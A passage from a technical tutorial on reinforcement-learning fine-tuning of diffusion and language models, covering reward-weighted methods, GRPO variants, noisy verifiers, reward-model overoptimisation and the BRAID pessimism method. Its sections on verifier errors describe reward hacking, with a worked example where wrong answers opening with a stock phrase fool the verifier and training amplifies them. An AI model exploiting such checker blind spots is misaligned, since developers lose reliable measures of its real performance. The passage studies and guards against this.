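Reward-weighted maximum likelihood takes a different route to the KL-penalised solution q. It fits the policy to q as if q were a dataset, by minimising KL(q‖p). Since q(x) is proportional to base(x) exp(r(x)/α), this amounts to maximising

E[exp(r(x)/α) log p(x)], with x drawn from the base model.

In practice, one draws outputs, scores them and trains on them with the usual pre-training loss, weighting each by exp(r/α). With α = 0.25, the weights of A, B and C are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. A typical batch of 20 contains 14 As, 5 Bs and one C, and their total weights have proportions 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, which match the solution found earlier. But the single C has more than half the weight, and the effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is only about 3.4. About a third of batches contain no C, and training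 on them pushes the policy to stop producing it.

For a diffusion model, Uehara and colleagues apply the weights at each denoising step without learning soft values. Their algorithm runs the current policy down to step t, then uses the base model to finish the image. It weights step t by exp(r/α), which on average equals the weight that the soft value would give. Each t needs a separate batch, so an update with 50 steps and 24 samples per step takes 1,200 reward evaluations.

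For an accurate black-box reward, they recommend this weighted method alongside PPO. It stays close to the base model by construction, and it isn't defined at α = 0, where all the weight would go to the single best sample. Staying close helps when the reward is a fallible model, and they generally prefer such methods in that case. It is a disadvantage when the reward is accurate and the developer wants outputs that score far above what the base model usually produces.

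The image experiments so far favour methods that also learn from bad samples. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared its GRPO method with three alternatives that used the same group size and changed only the update rule. One imitated the best image in each group, another weighted all the images by a softmax of their rewards, and the third trained on the best and worst images as a preference pair. GRPO won by a large margin on both tasks, even against versions of the alternatives that refreshed the sampling policy every 40 steps. The reward-weighted method did not improve over time. Its weights are always positive, so it imitates poor images too, only less strongly. The comparison comes from GRPO's proponents and measures gains in a known reward, the setting that suits the weighted method least.

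### Denoising steps as actions

Two papers from 2023 brought policy gradients to diffusion models. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues) introduced DDPO, and *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues) combined a policy gradient with the KL penalty. The probability that a diffusion model produces a given image is hard to compute, but each denoising step is a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. The log probability of a step is, up to a constant, minus the squared distance between the drawn x_{t−1} and the mean, divided by twice the variance. The gradient therefore moves the mean towards the drawn x_{t−1} if the step was well rewarded and away from it if the step was poorly rewarded.

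Flow-matching models generate deterministically once the starting noise is fixed, so their steps have no probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues add noise at every step and correct the velocity to keep the distribution of images at each noise level the same. Each step then samples from a normal distribution, so GRPO applies unchanged. With too little added noise, the images in a group hardly differ and learning slows. Adding too much ruins the images, and they all score zero.

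They also generate training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40. Using fewer steps blurs details and shifts colours, but the images can still be ranked within their group. This makes training more than four times faster with no loss of final reward, and the finished model still uses 40 steps.

The rewards in these experiments are programs. For a prompt that asks for N objects, the counting reward is one minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. The text reward is one minus the number of character edits needed to correct the rendered text, divided by the text's length. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liu and colleagues raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. The gains extended to prompts unlike those used in training. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model's accuracy on prompts for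 five or six rose from 13% to 48%, and on 20 object types left out of training, its overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90.

The KL penalty helped preserve image quality and variety with little loss in the target score. GenEval reached 95% with or without the penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, training without the penalty kept quality high, but different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty slowed training, but stopping an unpenalised run early did not give the same result.

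### Training on noised images instead of sampling paths

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use step probabilities. It generates images with any sampler, scores them and keeps only the finished images. As in pre-training, it then adds noise to an image and has the network predict the velocity v that leads back to it. The difference is that the reward determines whether the policy is trained to move towards v or away from it.

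First, the method converts each reward to a number r between 0 and 1, where an image of average quality for its prompt gets 0.5. The loss is

r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²,

with v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_policy and v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_policy. At β = 1, v⁺ is the policy's own velocity and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old policy's velocity. Suppose the velocity were a single number, with 1.0 from the old policy and 1.4 as the value that leads to the image. For a very good image (r = 1), the loss is lowest when the policy gives 1.4. For a very bad one (r = 0), the mirror image should be 1.4, which puts the policy at 0.6. An average image leaves it at 1.0, just as a zero advantage would in GRPO.

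Without the negative half of the loss, rewards collapsed almost at once. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with language models, where training on good samples alone remains a strong baseline. The policy that generates the images also has to lag behind the one being trained. With no lag, training was fast at first and then unstable, while a long lag made it very slow, so Zheng and colleagues start with a short lag and lengthen it.

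In head-to-head runs, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting points aren't comparable, though, because 0.24 is the base model's score without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the same base model scores 0.63, so much of DiffusionNFT's gain recovers what guidance already provides, although the final model no longer needs the second network run. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to models that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path.

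### Where to spend the samples

*Reward Score Matching* shows that DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO all estimate the same quantity, the slope of the expected reward at each denoising step. They multiply the final reward by the random noise added at that step and average over many samples. A one-dimensional example shows why this needs so many samples. Let the reward be 0.5 + 0.1ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The average of reward times noise is 0.1, the correct slope, but the individual products have a standard deviation of 0.52. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the slope takes about 2,700 draws. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 first reduces this to 200. In the paper's own toy experiments, subtracting the sample mean also cut the error without extra computation.

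For a fixed number of samples, the estimates are noisiest at the late steps, when the image is nearly finished. Branching, or continuing the same half-finished image several times and comparing the results, can reduce this noise. TempFlow-GRPO, a descendant of Flow-GRPO, branches equally at every step and then gives less weight to the noisy late ones. *Reward Score Matching* argues for concentrating samples on the steps where they are useful, which depend on the reward. For GenEval the early steps matter most, since they largely settle which objects appear and where. With branching concentrated on those steps, the redesigned method reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO's reported run.

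The fivefold figure is rough. The team lacked the resources to rerun the baseline, so it read the baseline's progress off a published graph. It therefore couldn't compare how far the two policies had moved from the base model, and a policy that drifts further can gain reward faster. On other rewards, where the team ran both methods, its redesigns also learned faster at a similar or smaller KL divergence from the base model.

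### Language models trained with verifiers

For a language model, the known reward usually comes from a verifier, which compares a final answer with the correct one or runs a program against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known demonstration, trained its R1-Zero model from a base model using GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning. Rule-based rewards were given for correct answers and for the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer as the policy began checking its work and trying other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either.

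Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how far such gains continue as compute increases. They found that accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. For stable recipes, they could use the early part of the curve to forecast the rest of a run of 100,000 processor-hours. Choices such as how to normalise advantages mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, while some other choices changed the ceiling. A short comparison can therefore favour the wrong recipe, because the one that is ahead early may level off lower.

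RL can work with very few distinct training problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) filled every batch with copies of a single maths problem. This raised the accuracy of a small maths-specialised model on MATH500, a standard test set, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems did no better. Most of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, and 8.6 points remained after correcting for that. This suggests that RL here mainly draws out abilities the model already had from pre-training, and the result may not carry over to models that lack them.

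Training on a single problem can still require many reward evaluations, because the model generates a new set of answers for each copy of the problem and the verifier has to check them all.

### Counting the reward evaluations

DiffusionNFT scores 1,152 images in each round of training, in 48 groups of 24. If each of its roughly 1,000 GenEval steps is one round, the run needed about 1.15 million reward evaluations. Flow-GRPO also uses groups of 24, and its 5,000 steps would need 5.8 million evaluations if each step also had 48 groups. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million checked answers.

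A detector that takes a tenth of a second per image could score 1.15 million images in 32 hours, or in 80 minutes with 24 copies running in parallel. Generating the images takes far more compute, so there is little reason to limit the number scored. A physics simulation that takes a minute per output would need 800 days to score the same number on one processor, or about 19 hours on 1,000. Scoring fewer outputs then begins to matter. One way to do this is to reuse scored outputs from earlier policies, which *OP-GRPO* (2026) does for flow models with a correction for the change in policy.

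Laboratory assays would be too expensive and too slow. At an assumed $10 each, 1.15 million measurements would cost $11.5 million. More laboratories could shorten each round, but the rounds would still have to run one after another, because each batch comes from the policy updated on the previous results. If each round took a week, 1,000 rounds would take 19 years. A single round would require 1,152 measurements and change the policy only slightly.

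## Errors in rewards that are treated as known

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which many papers use as a known reward, is itself a reward model trained on more than 400,000 human ratings. It computes its score from an image's CLIP embedding, a list of numbers summarising the picture's content. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the predictor as an unknown reward that stands in for human taste in its experiments. The training algorithm can request only 15,360 scores from the predictor and has to fit a separate reward model to them.

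A network that predicts people's ratings of images is a known reward if the developer's goal is a high score from that network. If the developer instead wants images that people like, the same score is only an estimate learned from old labels, and it may be wrong about images unlike the ones people rated.

A docking program computes its score exactly, but the score may not match the result of a laboratory test. In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues reserve the known-reward settings for accurate rewards, which they consider standard in computer vision and common in scientific simulation. Yet they also call black-box rewards "computational proxies". A proxy that ranks the base model's molecules well can still give wrong scores to the unusual molecules that training has pushed the policy to generate.

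Verifiers make mistakes too. A maths checker may reject 12/36 when the stored answer is 1/3, and unit tests accept any program that fails only on inputs they don't cover.

### What random errors do to learning

Let the true reward be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The false-negative rate, FN, is the probability that the verifier rejects a correct output. The false-positive rate, FP, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A correct output therefore earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases:

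expected observed reward = FP + (1 − FN − FP) × true reward.

With FN = 0.10 and FP = 0.05, correct outputs earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so the slope is 0.85. The constant 0.05 drops out of the policy gradient, as a baseline would. The expected gradient still points in the right direction but is only 85% as long. In the KL-penalised objective, this has the same effect as raising α by 18%. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these factors but not the direction.)

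When FN and FP add up to 1, the slope is zero and the verdicts carry no information. If the sum is greater than 1, the verifier accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and training lowers accuracy.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. They trained it with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, treating the unit test results as ground truth and flipping them at random at chosen rates. The table gives accuracy on 594 held-out problems, averaged over five runs.

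| FN | FP | Slope | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning reverses direction where the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues argue that, as long as the slope is positive, errors slow training without changing where it ends. The experiment can't confirm this because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind.

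The two runs with a slope of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. At the base model's accuracy, a verifier with FN = 0.70 and no false positives accepts 4% of programs, all of them correct. With the rates swapped, it accepts 74%, of which 17% are correct. Still, the difference in final accuracy is about eight problems. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that late in training, errors die out faster when there are no false negatives, so the run without false negatives might overtake the other if both were trained longer.

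### Errors that depend on the output

The formula assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the output is correct. Real verifiers tend to err on particular kinds of output. Cai and colleagues show that the gradient then gains an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's errors and the direction in which each output moves the policy. For example, if wrong answers containing a certain phrase pass more often than other wrong answers, training makes the phrase more common.

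Suppose that 25% of the base model's answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of these. Another 3% of answers are wrong but open with a phrase that makes the verifier always accept them. The verifier accepts 1% of the remaining wrong answers. On the base model's outputs, FN is 0.10 and FP is 0.05, as before. But in the KL-penalised solution, each answer's reward is its own acceptance rate, and the wrong answers with the phrase have the highest rate.

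| Policy | Correct | Wrong, with phrase | Other wrong | Training score | FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0% | 3.0% | 72.0% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| α = 0.25 | 79.3% | 14.2% | 6.5% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| α = 0.1 | 75.4% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| α = 0.025 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises and then collapses, while the training score keeps climbing. The verifier is the same in every row, but its false-positive rate rises because that rate is an average over the policy's wrong answers, and training changes which wrong answers the policy gives. The same overoptimisation occurs with learned reward models.

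Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, had false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% on answers that opened with a line like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

They also ran an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, with errors that depended on the output. FP was 0.20, and FN was 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict, so repeated sampling couldn't average the errors out. The slope was positive for every format (0.75 or 0.35), yet ordinary GRPO lowered average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. A positive slope is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the experiment with random flips suggests.

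Wrong reference answers are another source of systematic error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On an affected problem, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts the most common wrong one, so the slope is negative there. Training can still succeed if what the model learns from the clean problems outweighs this. With up to 30% of answers replaced, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of clean training. Qwen still trained well on maths and science problems with 70% replaced, but its results on graph problems got worse at 50%, as did Llama's results.

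A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the findings of two other papers with seemingly contradictory titles concern different kinds of noise: random flips in the first, and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors in the second. The first, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), studies code. In its controlled experiments, the noise changes each time a problem comes up again, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't model persistent blind spots in a verifier. The second, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is mainly about wrong reference answers. It calls them a persistent bottleneck, whereas verifier errors are often fixable engineering faults.

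### Corrections and better checkers

A developer has to measure errors before correcting for them, and the usual figures are easy to misread. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The false-negative rate is instead the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, so it also depends on how many answers the checker accepts. If all the accepted answers were correct, the rate would be about 28% for a checker that accepted half of all answers and about 60% for one that accepted a fifth.

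Cai and colleagues test two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with

(observed reward − FP) / (1 − FN − FP).

With the rates from the first example, an accepted answer counts as 1.12 and a rejected one as −0.06, so the average is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The forward correction needs only FN. It multiplies an accepted answer's gradient by FN (0.10 here) and a rejected answer's by FN − 1 (−0.90). The average weight is then 0 for correct answers and −0.85 for wrong ones, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers.

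Both corrections only rescale or shift the observed reward. GRPO's standardisation within each group would cancel them, so Cai and colleagues leave that step out. But when the error rates are constant, rescaling or shifting the reward doesn't change the average direction of the plain policy gradient either. The forward correction, for instance, only subtracts a fixed baseline of 1 − FN. Any benefit has to come from the size of the updates, their noise, or how they interact with clipping and the KL penalty. Cai and colleagues compare their corrections with ordinary GRPO, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of dropping the standardisation.

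For real verifier errors, they estimate the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects) during training by sending a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that checks them again. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,024 answers and rejects 624. TinyV rechecks 62 of the rejected answers and accepts 14. Scaled up to all 624, that is about 140 false negatives, so the estimated rate is 140/(140 + 400), or 26%. This estimate relies on TinyV being right and on the rule-based checker having almost no false positives.

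The table gives average accuracy on the six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" means that an answer gets the reward if TinyV overturns its rejection.

| Model | Base | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rule + appeals | Rule + appeals + forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
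| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Replacing the rule-based checker with a language-model judge worsened results for all four models, and Llama ended up below its starting point. Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four, plausibly because a judge that recovers correct answers also accepts wrong ones. Adding the forward correction beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but with eight tries per problem, that advantage disappeared for the smaller Qwen maths model and for Llama.

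In the experiment with format-dependent errors, the backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%, compared with 17.6% for ordinary GRPO. These errors violate the assumption behind both corrections, which is another reason to suspect that part of the gain comes from the different update rule.

Cai and colleagues also tried a stronger checker based on the Math-Verify library, which recognises more equivalent forms of an answer. With the smaller Qwen maths model and artificial error rates of 0.10 for false positives and 0.20 for false negatives, training on this checker's verdicts reached 30.7%, while using it only for appeals, together with the forward correction, reached 33.5%. For code, a larger set of unit tests lowers the false-positive rate, but *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* points out that no finite set can show that a program is correct on every input.

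### When to stop treating the reward as known

The clearest warning sign is a growing gap between the training score and an independent check of the same policy's outputs. The formula gives the expected gap. With FN = 0.10 and FP = 0.05, a policy with a true accuracy of 79% should have a training score of about 0.72, but in the example with the phrase it scored 0.86. No policy can average more than 0.90 under those error rates, so the score of 0.92 at α = 0.1 shows, without any new labels, that the rates have changed.

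The training score is rarely such a clear warning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama's training scores on maths were almost the same however many reference answers were wrong, because the model was learning the wrong answers too. When models were instead rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, the reward suddenly jumped during long runs and accuracy then fell, so a sudden jump in the score is a reason to check.

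*Checking the Checkers* recommends recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward and measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The sample should include rejected outputs, because accepted outputs alone can hide a large rise in the false-positive rate. In the phrase example, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose only from 14% for the base model to 17% at α = 0.25, while the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 69%. A random sample of 200 outputs measures an accuracy of 79% to within about 6 points, which is enough to distinguish it from the 95% implied by the training score under the original error rates.

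The check also must not share the training reward's weaknesses. A second judge that overrates the same phrase would not reveal the problem. For an aesthetic score, people can rate a sample of the policy's latest images, and for a docking score, a laboratory can test a few of the policy's molecules. If the gap between the training score and the check keeps widening, more training on the same score will probably widen it further. The developer can return to the checkpoint that did best on the independent check and repair the verifier. If the verifier can't be repaired, its score is in practice a reward model, and further progress depends on labels.

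## Learning a reward from a fixed set of labels

A developer who has only an archive of laboratory measurements or stored human choices can't request new labels to correct the reward model's predictions. The remaining options are to keep the policy close to the labelled outputs or to lower the predicted reward wherever the labels provide little support for the prediction.

### Fitting the reward model

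The reward model predicts a reward r̂(x) for each output x. When the labels are ratings, the developer fits the model by minimising the sum of (r̂(x) − y)² over the labelled outputs, where y is the rating of x. If the model had a separate parameter for every output, the best fit would be each labelled output's average rating, and the model could not predict rewards for unlabelled outputs. A neural network shares its parameters across outputs, so a label on one output also changes the predictions for others. For text, the reward model is usually a pre-trained language model with an added output layer that returns a single number.

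With choices, the developer maximises the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood,

Σ log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Each choice trains the model to raise the predicted reward of the chosen option relative to the other. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the difference in rewards is one minus the probability the model gave that choice, so it is 0.05 for a choice predicted with probability 0.95 and 0.8 for one predicted with probability 0.2. If C beats A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the likelihood is highest when C's predicted reward exceeds A's by log(73/27) ≈ 1, which is the true difference in the toy case.

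Rare outputs appear in few comparisons, which makes their rewards hard to learn. Among 20 pairs drawn from the base model, an average of only 1.4 compare A with C and 0.5 compare B with C. If C wins its single comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the predicted difference in C's favor grows, so the fit has no finite solution unless the developer limits the range of rewards. Large differences are also hard to measure from choices, because the better output wins 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain error bounds that grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and they attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model itself.

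### From error on the labels to error under the policy

A reward model can be accurate on average over the labelled outputs and still be wrong about most of what the policy produces. Let data(x) be the distribution of the labelled outputs, p(x) the policy's distribution, and e(x) = |r̂(x) − r(x)| the size of the reward model's error. The mean error under the policy is

E_p[e] = Σ p(x) e(x) = E_data[(p(x)/data(x)) e(x)].

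The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares, so

E_p[e] ≤ √(C_cov × E_data[e²]), with C_cov = E_data[(p(x)/data(x))²].

The coverage coefficient C_cov equals 1 when the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the labelled ones, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that are rare in the data. Suppose that the labels in the toy case come from the base model and that the policy is the KL-penalised solution at α = 0.25. Then

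C_cov = 0.13²/0.70 + 0.35²/0.25 + 0.52²/0.05 ≈ 5.9,

and output C alone accounts for about 5.4 of this. If the root-mean-square error on the labelled data is 0.1, the mean error under the policy can be as high as √5.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24. That worst case occurs with errors of about 0.01 on A, 0.06 on B and 0.43 on C. A weaker penalty makes coverage worse. C_cov is 1.1 at α = 1 and 18.7 at α = 0.1.

Choices determine rewards only up to a constant, so Huang and colleagues apply the same argument to differences in reward between an output of the policy and an output of the base model. They also note that C_cov is, up to scaling and a constant, the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, and argue that the KL divergence is too weak a substitute. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 10% to an output that the base model produces once in a million draws, and otherwise imitates the base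 model. Its KL divergence is about 1.06, slightly less than in the toy solution. Its C_cov is about 10,000, because C_cov depends on the probability ratio itself, while the KL divergence depends only on the ratio's logarithm. The KL penalty would therefore be small even though the policy gets a tenth of its outputs from a region where the labels give almost no information about the reward.

### How overoptimisation develops

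In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised policies against these smaller models.

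They did this with RL and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They measured distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. In both cases, the true reward rose and then fell as d grew, following simple formulas with two fitted constants, a and b. Differentiating the formulas gives the peaks.

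| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. For RL, the constant a was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while b fell as the reward model grew. The peak is sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 makes the peak 25% higher and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to 41.

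More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve it. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the true reward reached at a given KL divergence. It made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits Huang and colleagues' argument that KL divergence measures the wrong thing.

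For the true reward to fall, the errors in the predicted reward have to change as the policy moves. If the errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high predictions would partly select for noise, but the true reward would still rise. With noise that has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, a gain of 1 in predicted reward brings a gain of 0.8 in true reward. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality throughout the labelled data but not in the much longer answers that an optimised policy writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review with the same title as the textbook, lists repetition, verbosity and exaggerated style among the usual symptoms.

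*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula for these curves also fits methods that train on stored choices without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the true reward. For best-of-n, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the chosen response's predicted reward exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v log n) on average. This holds if the prediction errors average zero for each prompt and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for n = 16 and 0.37 for n = 1,000.

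This limit grows roughly in proportion to d. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the predicted reward also eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, while the true reward fell behind by an extra bd². Such a gap would eventually exceed the limit, which suggests that real reward models make large errors more often than Afrin and Shihab assume.

### Subtracting the uncertainty: BRAID

The coverage bound concerns averages, whereas an uncertainty bound for each output lets the developer penalise just the outputs whose predicted reward might be far off. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called BRAID. The paper considers a biologist who has both a diffusion model trained on a large collection of natural sequences and a smaller archive of sequences with measured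 activity.

BRAID starts by fitting r̂ to the archive by least squares. It then estimates an uncertainty bound ĝ(x), which should satisfy |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ ĝ(x) for every output that the base model can produce. One way to get such a bound is from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an output's reward from the rewards of similar outputs. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, measures similarity. The bound is

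ĝ(x) = c √(k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₓ),

where kₓ lists the similarities between x and each labelled output, the matrix K holds the similarities among the labelled outputs, I is the identity matrix, λ reflects the noise in the labels, and c sets the overall width. The subtracted term is large when the archive contains many outputs similar to x. For neural networks, Uehara and colleagues compute similarity from the activations of the reward model's last layer.

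If the kernel equals 1 for identical outputs and 0 for different ones, the bound for an output with n labels simplifies to c√(λ/(n + λ)). For example, if c = 0.8, λ = 1 and the archive contains 255 measurements of A, 63 of B and none of C, the bounds are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, respectively.

The bootstrap is the other way to get a bound. The developer resamples the archive with replacement to create several datasets, fits a separate network to each, and uses the lowest of their predictions as r̂ − ĝ. The predictions tend to be similar for outputs that resemble many labelled ones and to differ for others. Uehara and colleagues used three or four networks.

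BRAID then fine-tunes the policy on r̂ − ĝ with a KL penalty. Since the reward model is differentiable, they use reward backpropagation. The best policy is the familiar solution with the pessimistic reward in place of r:

p̂(x) = base(x) exp((r̂(x) − ĝ(x))/α) / Z.

Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C, with C's reward extrapolated from A and B. Subtracting the bounds gives −0.05, 0.4 and 0.2. At α = 0.25, the policies are as follows.

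| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward if C is worth 0.2 | Mean reward if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pessimism | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| With pessimism | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Pessimism raises the average reward by 0.05 if C is much worse than predicted and lowers it by 0.31 if the prediction is right. It improves the average reward only if C's true reward is below about 0.32. Pessimism compares better on the full objective, which also penalizes KL divergence. If C's true reward is 0.2, the pessimistic policy scores 0.24 and the other policy almost zero, compared with 0.135 for the base model. Pessimism therefore protects against errors in the reward model, but it gives up a lot of reward when the model extrapolates well.

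### Why BRAID needs both penalties

The KL penalty can't replace the uncertainty bound because the base model and the archive cover different outputs. The base model produces C 5% of the time, so the KL penalty treats C as a normal but somewhat rare output. The penalty doesn't depend on the archive, where C never appears. A policy that produces only realistic outputs can therefore still produce some whose reward nobody has measured.

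The uncertainty bound can't replace the KL penalty either. For example, a fourth output, D, might be a scrambled sequence that no cell could use. If the network predicts a reward of 1 for D with a bound of 0.5, D's pessimistic reward of 0.5 is higher than B's 0.4, and a policy trained without the KL penalty would always produce D. The base model gives D a probability of zero, so the KL-penalised solution excludes it whatever its predicted reward. Uehara and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty bound can help exclude invalid outputs when the base model covers everything in the archive, but the bound doesn't use what the base model learned about which outputs are valid.

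### What the regret theorems guarantee

Uehara and colleagues compare the fine-tuned policy p̂ with an arbitrary competitor π. Write J(p) for the true KL-penalised objective and L(p) for the same objective with r̂ − ĝ as the reward. If the uncertainty bound holds, L(p) is never more than J(p). Fine-tuning maximises L, so

J(p̂) ≥ L(p̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − 2E_π[ĝ(x)].

The last step holds because r̂ − ĝ is at most 2ĝ below the true reward. The fine-tuned policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of π, is therefore at most twice the average uncertainty over π's outputs. Errors on other outputs don't affect this bound. In the toy case, p̂ falls short of a policy that always produces B by at most 0.2. For a policy that always produces C, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

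The theorem then replaces the average under π with one over the labelled data:

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2√(C_π × E_data[ĝ(x)²]),

where C_π is the largest ratio of π(x) to data(x). With enough labels, BRAID nearly matches any policy that the archive covers well.

That alone wouldn't let it beat the best sequence in the archive. A corollary for Gaussian processes replaces C_π, which measures coverage of whole outputs, with a measure of how well the labeled data cover features. The regret then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For example, if the reward is a sum of contributions from short patterns, we can use an archive that contains each pattern to determine the value of a sequence that combines all the good ones, even though nobody has measured that combination. The result requires the true reward to have the assumed form.

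### Results on DNA, RNA and images

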